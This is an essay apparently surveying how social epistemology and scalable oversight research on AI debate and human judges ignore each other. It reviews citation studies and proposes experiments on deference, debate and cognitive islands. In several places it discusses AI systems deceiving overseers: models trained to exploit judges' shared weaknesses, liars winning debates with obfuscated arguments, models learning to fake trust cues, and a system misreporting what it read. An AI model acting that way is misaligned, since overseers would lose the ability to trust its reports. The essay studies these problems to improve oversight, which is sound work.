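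Training makes this worse than in Goldman's example, where nobody adjusts the guru to say whatever his followers would approve. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it. An answer that exploits a weakness the judges share will pass that filter, and a model trained on such answers will produce more of them.

Nearly all of these measurements compare answers that models gave separately, so they provide little evidence about a model that reads another's reasoning, looks for objections and agrees only if it finds none. Philosophers distinguish this kind of agreement, as in Goldman's second route to independence and Lackey's case of the student who checks before copying. Two models whose separate answers are highly correlated could still usefully check each other if one is more likely to accept the other's reasoning when it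 is sound than when it is not.

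## What keeps the two fields apart

Nobody appears to have counted how often social epistemologists and scalable oversight researchers cite each other. The closest studies measure larger groups, such as researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, or technical and interdisciplinary teams. They find that these groups are separated, though less than the headline figures suggest.

### Who writes papers with whom

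In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched only one list and "mixed" if it matched both. They labelled authors the same way, based on their papers, and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

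Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two people with the same label. They do not explain how they treat ties to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, but their figures imply that they exclude these ties. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties are to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are to other ethics authors. For every tie between the two groups, there are then about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83%, are within a group. The same calculation reproduces their overall figures after they remove the best-connected authors.

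Among authors who have published only on safety or only on ethics, about five in six co-author ties are within the same field. If those authors had picked co-authors at random, about half would be. The separation is clear, but the figure covers only half the network. Authors can also easily be labelled as mixed, since "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword.

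Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. It was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another.

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied 101,919 papers posted from 2014 to 2024 on the preprint repository arXiv. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems. The share of those sentences written by teams of only computer scientists and engineers rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share written by teams with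 a social scientist or humanist, but no natural scientist, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

Those mixed teams still wrote more about society per paper, at 20.9% of sentences compared with 7.8% for purely technical teams. The technical teams' share of all papers did not change significantly, so much of the shift came from those teams writing more about social topics. Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences' demands for impact statements may have encouraged this, or that the field has moved from basic methods to applications. Some authors classified as computer scientists because of their publications may also be computational social scientists. A sociologist who publishes in sociology journals would not appear in the data.

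Neither study measures citation between social epistemology and scalable oversight. Roytburg and Miller discuss scalable oversight as a safety problem, but use it only as one of many keywords for selecting papers. Neither of their keyword lists includes "testimony" or "expertise". They also acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture intellectual influence. Markus and colleagues group philosophers with all other humanists and social scientists. If a philosopher cited the original debate proposal in a philosophy journal, neither study's result would change.

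In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched 3,555 safety and ethics papers for references to the other field. They found none in 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But their measure can't detect a refusal, because it also counts a paper on noisy data that had no reason to mention ethics.

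### How to audit the citations

Their method could be adapted to the two fields. An audit would start with two sets of works published since 2018. One would contain papers and substantial forum posts on scalable oversight, found by their vocabulary and by their citations of the original debate and sandwiching papers. The other would contain work by social epistemologists on believing or trusting AI systems. The auditors should not use citations of the other field to choose either set, because they would be counting those citations.

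They would then draw a random sample from each set, balanced by year and type of publication. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a precedent in its preregistered plan to have two people code each of at least 30 alignment papers from four subfields. Its pilot covered only ten papers and gave an upper bound of 27.8% on the prevalence of one practice, which is the figure the standard formula gives when none of the ten papers follows the practice. If none of 200 oversight papers cited social epistemology, the upper bound would be 1.9%, so a sample of about that size would be worth the effort.

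Two coders, one from each field, would separately score every paper on a scale adapted from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh:

1. The paper never mentions the other field.
2. It cites the other field in passing.
3. It engages with the other field's claims.
4. The other field's claims are its central topic.

For papers at levels 2 to 4, the coders would also decide whether the work uses the other field's ideas or only cites them. For papers at level 1, they would look for rediscoveries using criteria, such as independence and track records, fixed in advance.

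The scoring takes judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score their papers and checked 272 of its scores themselves. On the engagement scale, their agreement with the model was κ = 0.48. It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second figure does not measure independent agreement. Coders in the new audit should finish their own scoring before they see anyone else's.

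A low citation rate would mean little without a comparison, so the auditors should also count how often oversight papers cite psychology and economics, and how often the philosophers cite other machine learning research. Finally, they could write to authors who cited nothing from the other field and ask whether they knew its main works. A reference list doesn't show whether an author had read Goldman and found him irrelevant or had never heard of him.

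### Words and aims

An audit would measure the separation but not fully explain it. Vocabulary may be one cause, since a search for "scalable oversight" is unlikely to turn up a paper about novices and experts, and a search for "testimony" is unlikely to turn up one about weak judges. This is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. Both the Google DeepMind team and Karnatak and colleagues had read social epistemologists and wrote about human oversight, yet cited no work on scalable oversight. The cognitive science agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the words "experts" and "trustworthiness", which would quickly lead a reader to the philosophical literature, but it cites none of that literature.

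A difference in aims is better documented. AISI describes human supervision as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules and incentives so that people's behaviour produces a good result. In its agenda, AISI assumes that somebody could in theory discover whether each output is good or bad, and looks for ways to turn fallible judgements into training that favours the good ones. If a philosopher shows that a judge has no justification for believing either debater, an engineer still doesn't know which rule to change, and may not mind the lack of justification if the verdicts are right often enough to train on.

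But different aims don't have to prevent exchange. Goldman asks which expert is more likely to be right, and an experimenter can score answers to that question. Levy's proposal to change the environment instead of coaching novices is close to mechanism design. The same agenda has scientific goals too, and treats representative democracy as a special case of less capable judges supervising more capable agents. Social epistemologists would have much to say about that comparison. Different aims probably explain why each field ignores some of the other's conclusions, but not why each ignores the other's evidence about judges.

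### Imagined cases and measured ones

Philosophers often argue from imagined cases, such as the guru's followers or the student who copies in an exam, while machine learning researchers usually want numerical results. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks applicants to turn alignment's "abstract conceptual challenges into measurable tasks". Goldman does not provide such tasks for his five sources of evidence. He does not estimate, for instance, how much a track record should count against a good rebuttal, and a researcher who wanted to use his list would have to design the test.

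Turning a philosophical worry into an experiment takes work, but people have done it. Kim and colleagues' experiment on hiring, for instance, began with a worry raised in a philosophy journal. Philosophers also criticise measurements directly. One example is the criticism of probes, which are tools meant to read from a model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher now at Anthropic, and Daniel Herrmann argue that a probe might instead detect something else about the sentence, such as whether it contains a negation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite their work.

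Among the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as disengaged, the most common theme was what counts as good evidence for a safety claim. It appeared in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Standards of evidence may therefore connect the fields as well as separate them. The difference in method probably matters most for philosophical arguments that don't lead to predictions a benchmark could test.

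### Journals, preprints and forums

The fields also publish in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They still left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers publish and argue. Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving's discussion of whether debate can handle philosophy took place in a comment thread. A philosopher who followed only journals would have missed it, and one who did find it might hesitate to cite it.

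There is good evidence that the two fields publish in different places, but the effect on citation is a conjecture. Preprints and forum posts are free to read, so social epistemologists could easily find the debate literature if they looked for it. Journal articles are sometimes harder to access, and review can delay them, which matters more in a field where models change every few months. Delay can't explain why oversight researchers overlook a philosophy paper from 2001.

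Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Unlike a report of an experiment on the same question, a purely philosophical argument about how a judge should treat two debaters might well count as a position paper. The rule is too new to have caused the separation between the fields, but it could delay the kind of paper that philosophers are most likely to write for oversight researchers.

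### Funding and jobs

AISI's first funding round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 proposals for their relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team capability. The demand for actionable work may favour researchers who plan experiments over those who want to analyse what a judge is justified in believing. Nobody can tell whether it had that effect, or whether many social epistemologists applied, without a list of rejected proposals by discipline.

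Corporate funding doesn't seem to explain much of the separation. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers only about 2 percentage points more than average. They gave 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 72% for papers with no recorded funding. Eight of the ten fields were in computer science, whatever the funding. If AI researchers seldom read philosophy, that seems to be true across the whole field.

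AI companies hire philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Kasirzadeh and several others at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". One commenter, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, said that most advertised jobs at AI firms required programming experience. The list doesn't show how many other jobs require a technical background that most philosophers lack.

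Universities are hiring too. *ai and jobs in academic philosophy* (2026) reports that the share of advertisements mentioning AI on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for such posts, rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. The count for any one year could be off by 10% to 15%, far too little to change the trend. But an advertisement that mentions AI may be for an ethicist or a philosopher of mind rather than a social epistemologist. Companies seem to want ethicists as well. According to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, Sam Altman claimed that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. The same article reports that critics suspect firms hire philosophers partly to look ethical.

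A shortage of jobs is therefore becoming a weaker explanation for the separation. A shortage of jobs for people who study expertise and testimony may explain it better, but nobody has counted those jobs. Hiring a philosopher also doesn't guarantee contact with social epistemology, as Askell's part in the 2019 call shows.

### Unread basic texts

The simplest explanation is that few people in either field know the other's basic texts. The missing citations in papers on trust and on agreement between models fit this explanation but can't prove it, because authors also leave out works they know.

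Machine learning papers mostly cite recent work, which may help keep the two fields apart. For papers from 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and colleagues found that the average cited work was about five years old, and that authors most often cited work from two years earlier. When Irving and Askell wrote in 2019, Goldman's paper was 18 years old and Hardwig's was 34. A researcher who starts with recent machine learning papers and follows their references is unlikely to reach either paper. But age alone does not stop people from citing a useful text, since Kohli uses Condorcet, who wrote in the eighteenth century.

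The main papers on scalable oversight are recent and free, so their age can't explain why philosophers overlook the field. Philosophers may regard it as a technical matter of training models, or they may encounter AI mainly as users of finished products. Both explanations are conjectures that the audit's letters to authors could test.

Of these explanations, unfamiliarity fits the most evidence. It is also the easiest to fix, because Goldman's paper and the original debate proposal would take an afternoon to read. If people read both and still found nothing to use, the difference in aims would become the better explanation.

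### Whether the separation costs much

The separation may do little harm if the two problems are less alike than they look. Goldman's novice has to take experts as they are, but a developer can copy a debater, question the copy from an earlier point in the conversation, or retrain the debater under different rules. One project in AISI's first round, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will study "memory design", which means building AI systems to remember some things and forget others. A patient can't make a pharmacist forget an answer and then ask again to see whether she repeats it. A developer might learn little from research on human experts about how to use such powers.

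The developer has these powers, but most people who rely on an AI system have none of them. A user who reads one answer is still in nearly the same position as Hardwig's layperson. The developer's staff also have to decide whether to believe reports from colleagues and other AI systems about how the training went. The objection applies strongly to designing training, but much less to using what training produces.

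Oversight researchers might also manage without a theory of justification. Doctors can prescribe a drug that did well in trials without knowing how it works, and a developer could likewise adopt debate because judges reached more correct verdicts with it. Some researchers hope for mathematical guarantees instead. A supporter quoted by AISI argues that these suit cases where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning that training pushes a system to exploit any weakness in the solution. If researchers proved that honesty was the best strategy, the judge would not need to work out which debater seemed more expert.

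This argument is persuasive for questions with known answers, where experiments can settle whether a method works. For other questions, someone has to decide whether success on questions people can check is a good enough reason to trust the method on questions they can't. If there is a proof that the method works, someone still has to decide whether to accept its assumptions, including those about how reliably people judge. Social epistemologists could help with this problem of justification, but so could statisticians, who study when results carry over to new cases, and psychologists, who can measure how people judge. The loss from ignoring social epistemology may therefore be fairly small and limited to questions about when to rely on other people's word.

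Separation can even be useful because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, it lets communities pursue independent lines of inquiry without diluting them in a forced synthesis. By Goldman's rule, two fields that reach a conclusion separately support it more than if one had copied the other. Independent agreement adds little when the conclusion follows from probability theory, as the value of a second opinion does, because one correct proof is enough. It would add more for an empirical claim, such as that lay judges can recognise evasive answers, but people would benefit only if they knew about both sets of results.

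## Questions each field could put to the other

Goldman ended his 2001 paper by asking what kinds of education would make novices better at evaluating experts, and which intermediaries might help them. Oversight researchers are well placed to find out because they can show hundreds of judges the same dispute and vary one thing at a time. They also work with a kind of source that earlier philosophers never had to consider, one that learns from the verdicts of the people who consult it. Researchers in each field could usefully put three questions to those in the other.

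### Should judges defer to the model or weigh its view?

Anyone who runs an oversight method has to choose between preemption and the total evidence view, at least when telling judges whether to adopt the model's answer or weigh it alongside their other evidence.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore ended up right in about 18 of the 34 disagreements, whereas always deferring to the AI would have made them right in about 21.

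The lay judges in the first study by Recchia and colleagues were easier to persuade. After a conversation with the model, the odds they gave its original answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. People reviewing court judgments in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did better. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Telling judges to defer might therefore help those who are stubborn but harm those who are already too easily persuaded.

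Berger and colleagues propose a way to avoid the choice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By these figures, giving advice would be better if accepting an AI's error were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer.

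### A joint experiment

Philosophers and oversight researchers could test the two instructions together. They would give lay judges two-option questions, in subjects such as law and medicine, on which a model is right exactly 75% of the time, and tell all the judges that figure. Each judge would first answer alone and then read the model's answer and reasons. The researchers would tell a random half of the judges to adopt the model's answer whatever they had thought before, and the others to treat it as strong evidence and weigh it against their own reasons. Every judge would then give a final answer and say how confident they were.

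Judges who perfectly followed the first instruction, to defer to the model, would necessarily score 75% and catch none of its mistakes. The experiment would show whether people told to defer actually do, and what the others gain or lose by weighing the model's answer instead.

Philosophers could also vary what the judge knows. On half the questions, the judge would receive a relevant fact that the model did not have, such as a patient's earlier radiotherapy. The model would be right 75% of the time in both halves. Lange's rule makes an exception for evidence the system has probably not considered, so weighing should help most on the questions where the judge has the extra fact.

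The researchers should score the judges separately on the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Some studies measure neither and report only whether people with AI help are more accurate overall, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). These invented results for 100 questions show the danger:

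| Judges | Right answers when the model is right (75 questions) | Right answers when the model is wrong (25 questions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the model's answer | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Told to defer | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| Told to weigh | 63 | 10 | 73% |

The judges who weighed caught five times as many of the model's mistakes, but they also rejected nine more correct answers. The instruction seems to make little difference in the last column, but these judges did better if accepting a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than rejecting a right one.

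The overall score also depends on how often the model is right. If the same judges kept the same habits with a model that was right 95% of the time, those told to defer would score 92% and those told to weigh would score 82%. With a model that was right half the time, the scores would be 52% and 62%. The ranking would reverse even though no judge had become better or worse at spotting mistakes.

A real experiment shows a similar problem. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group scored higher (66.9% against 61.8%), but this need not reflect better judgement, because someone who followed the AI on a random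 five-sixths of the cars and overrode it on the rest would average 66.7%. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The difference on wrong advice between these two groups could be chance, but across all four groups in the experiment, people who saw the separate assessments overrode significantly less of the wrong advice.

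Measuring how many mistakes judges catch takes a larger sample than measuring overall accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of mistakes caught, each group would need about 350 judgements on questions the model gets wrong. The model gets only a quarter of the questions wrong, so each group would need about 1,400 judgements in all, or roughly 120 judges answering 12 questions each. The true number would be higher, because one judge's answers are not fully independent. Testing whether the notes change the effect would take several times as many people.

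Judges should also be able to withdraw an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to AI suspended judgement 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. People who could ask an AI almost never suspended judgement, even in the second study, where all the AI's advice was wrong. A later study paid 10 cents for a right answer, charged 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for suspending. If there were only two possible answers, those payments would never make suspending worthwhile, because the likelier answer has at least an even chance of being right. If a wrong answer cost 30 cents, judges would do better to suspend whenever they were less than 75% confident. Since the model's record alone supports 75% confidence, they would gain from answering only if they had further reason to believe the answer.

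If the judges who deferred did better, that would be a good reason not to tell lay judges to weigh the reasons themselves, but it would not prove that preemption is the right account of rational belief. The total evidence view describes someone who weighs reasons well, and lay judges may weigh them badly. If weighing helped only on the questions with notes, that would support Lange's exception. If judges who weighed scored above 75% even without notes, they would have improved on a better source by using their own reasons, which would seriously weaken the main argument for preemption.

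### Does winning a debate show expertise?

In indirect argumentative justification, a listener infers that whoever argues better knows more, and that whoever knows more is right. Philosophers could ask oversight researchers whether either inference is reliable in practice.

Goldman distinguishes the primary questions in a field, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. He allows that someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense, even if they are wrong about the primary ones. A debater could win with that kind of expertise while defending the wrong answer. In most debate experiments, researchers assign the answers at random, so a debater who knows more is no more likely to be given the right one.

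An experiment could vary debaters' knowledge and persuasive skill separately. Researchers would give only one debater the source material, and would train either that debater or its opponent to persuade. In half the debates, researchers would assign the answers. In the other half, the informed debater would choose its own answer and the opponent would argue against it. Judges would say which debater seemed to know more and, separately, which was right.

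The researchers could replace the technical terms with invented words so that judges can't assess the content directly. For example, "the remedy induces the enzyme" might become "the remedy flumes the dorvase". If judges still picked out the informed debater more often than chance, that would give some support to inferring knowledge from performance. If they mostly picked the trained persuader, designers of debates should focus on evidence that judges can check for themselves.

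### What can a judge do on a cognitive island?

In some subjects, outsiders can't check experts' results even indirectly. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field obvious if outsiders can tell whether its results are good. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because people can see that planes rarely crash. A field is subtle if only experts can tell good results from bad. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. The most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and perhaps philosophy. Much conceptual research on AI safety may be close to an island too, since people evaluate it mostly by thinking about it.

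Nguyen accepts that a complete novice on an island cannot find an expert, but points out that many people who want advice already know something. They may notice that an adviser keeps raising arguments that, on reflection, are better than their own. They may also trust a friend on a subject where they have a blind spot, because the friend is sound on everything they can judge for themselves.

People may use their own judgement to choose advisers and then treat the advisers' agreement as confirmation. Someone who starts out more wrong than right will choose bad advisers and become surer of their mistakes, even if they are neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Irving and Askell conjectured a similar threshold for debate judges. Training could make the problem worse, because a model that learns from a judge's approval will learn which arguments that judge finds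 better on reflection.

Researchers could test this by building an artificial island. They would take a subject with known answers, hide them from the judges, and teach each judge a set of principles, some of them false. Over several rounds, judges would choose among AI advisers and revise their views. If Nguyen is right, judges who start with mostly true principles should improve and those who start with mostly false ones should get worse. The experiment could also show where the boundary between these two outcomes lies, and whether training the advisers on judges' approval moves it.

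One proposed escape is to stop choosing advisers and listen to everyone. Nguyen reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's simulations, this led people towards the truth only if confident people were more likely to be right, an assumption Nguyen considers wildly implausible. The assumption is more plausible for AI models whose confidence matches their accuracy, but nobody can check whether it does on a cognitive island.

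A judge who lacks expertise in a field may do better to look for a check that a layperson can use. Nguyen lists number theory as a subtle field because a layperson can't tell a good proof from computer-generated nonsense. Software can now check a formal proof step by step, and a layperson can see whether the proof passed, although it still takes expertise to know whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. This is a reason for oversight researchers to use AI systems to invent new checks, as well as to argue in front of judges.

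### Which criteria survive when a source trains to meet them?

Oversight researchers could ask epistemologists which of Goldman's five sources of evidence are still useful when developers train the expert on the novice's verdicts. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* discusses a related case, "strategic expertise", in which any or all of the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from ours, and we may not know which.

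A cue is useful only if it accompanies true answers more often than false ones. Suppose an AI system cites published research for 80% of its true answers and 40% of its false ones. A citation then doubles the odds that an answer is true. If judges reward citations and training raises those figures to 98% and 95%, a citation multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so judges learn almost nothing from it.

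Philosophers could try to explain what makes a cue resist this. Perhaps the cue must come from something the source does not control. Goldman compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is, and neither depends on how well the witness testifies. For an AI system, a similar check might be a log, kept by separate software, showing whether the system opened the documents it cites. The log would establish only that the system was in a position to know, since the system could still misreport what it read.

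People may keep trusting a cue after it stops being informative. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments of the photographs and specifications agreed. When the assessments agreed, showing them to people made them follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on the wrong answer.

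An experiment could rank the criteria. Researchers would train copies of one model, each to satisfy a judge who relies on a different criterion, such as good rebuttals or agreement from other models. After each round of training, they would measure how much more often true answers met the criterion than false ones did. The criteria for which this gap shrank most slowly would be the best candidates for oversight, though a stronger model might learn to meet them with false answers too.

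### Do unanswered arguments still show who knows more?

Obfuscated arguments can give a liar the dialectical superiority that Goldman takes as a sign of expertise. He says the sign is not conclusive, so a few such cases would not refute him. Its value depends on how often bad arguments go unanswered compared with good ones. If both kinds go unanswered equally often, the judge learns nothing from an opponent's silence.

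A judge might have reason to doubt an argument without finding its flaw. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all look sound, and the judge assesses such steps correctly 99% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is only about 37%. If a rival argument has five steps that look sound, and the judge assesses steps like those correctly 95% of the time, the chance is about 77%. The judge could reasonably prefer the short argument. But this reasoning counts equally against correct long arguments, and some technical truths may have no short argument.

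Epistemologists could work out how much weight a judge should give an honest debater who says only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The statement is testimony, and it might deserve a good deal of weight if the debater has a strong record of being right about such things, provided that record includes false alarms.

Oversight researchers could test any proposal on physics and mathematics problems with known answers. They would pair each obfuscated argument with a sound one of similar length and difficulty, and give both an opponent who fails to find a mistake. If judges could not tell the two apart, indirect argumentative justification would fail for problems of that kind, and judges should suspend belief, which people with access to AI advice seldom seem willing to do.

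### What justifies belief when no human knows more than the model?

Sandwiching depends on experts who can score the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on them even when the AI is already better than most people. The team measured accuracy as agreement with an answer key written by human raters it considered especially good. Its AI system checked whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate and was right 87.7% of the time, while human raters averaged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see evidence the AI had found, but not its opinion.

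An answer key written by people becomes misleading once the model is better than they are. Suppose the key is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. A model that is right on 97% of them, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, would score about 92%. A worse model that gave the same answer as the key every time, including the key's mistakes, would score 100%.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has suggested looking for an answer in the history of science, since scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew or could verify in advance. He describes four ways people manage this:

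1. They test ideas against results, such as experiments and working inventions.
2. They review one another's work. He includes debate here and is sceptical of it, because reviewers have also rewarded findings that did not replicate.
3. They work on a problem for a long time in good faith and share what they find.
4. They bet on their beliefs in markets, which can reward a good idea before anyone sees the result.

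He thinks training methods modelled on good-faith work and on markets deserve more attention. An AI system could think about a problem for a long time and then train on what it found, or earn rewards for ideas that change a good forecast.

Much of this list resembles Goldman's. Results provide track records, markets reward people for having good ones, and peer review provides agreement and appraisal by other experts. Good faith is different, because overseers cannot assume a model has it when they are trying to find out whether the model is honest. One reader replied that science depends on recruiting unusually honest people and does little to keep them honest. Another pointed out that results and markets don't seem to apply to philosophy. That leaves good-faith work, which would require an AI system that was already trustworthy and good at philosophy.

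The history of science is also a biased sample, since people remember the theories that succeeded. Historians and philosophers could test Hubinger's suggestion by choosing disputes from a particular period regardless of how they ended. For each dispute, they would record which side reviewers, forecasters and the available experiments supported at the time, then count how often each was right. This would show which of the four methods had deserved trust before the answer was known, though only for disputes that were eventually settled.

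A reader who designs markets in which AI systems trade on mathematical claims made the most promising proposal for handling claims that may never be settled. If nothing is ever tested, the systems could all agree on a consistent but false picture. The reader's untested hypothesis is that checking a few claims would prevent this, provided the other claims were connected to them. Nguyen describes the same kind of connection between particle physics and working reactors.

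Researchers could try this with a network of linked claims whose answers they know. They would reward AI systems using the answers to 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the claims, and measure accuracy on the rest. If accuracy rose sharply after a few checks, a developer would have some justification for believing a model about untested claims closely linked to tested ones. If accuracy rose only on the claims nearest to the tested ones, the developer would have to treat the more distant claims as a cognitive island.
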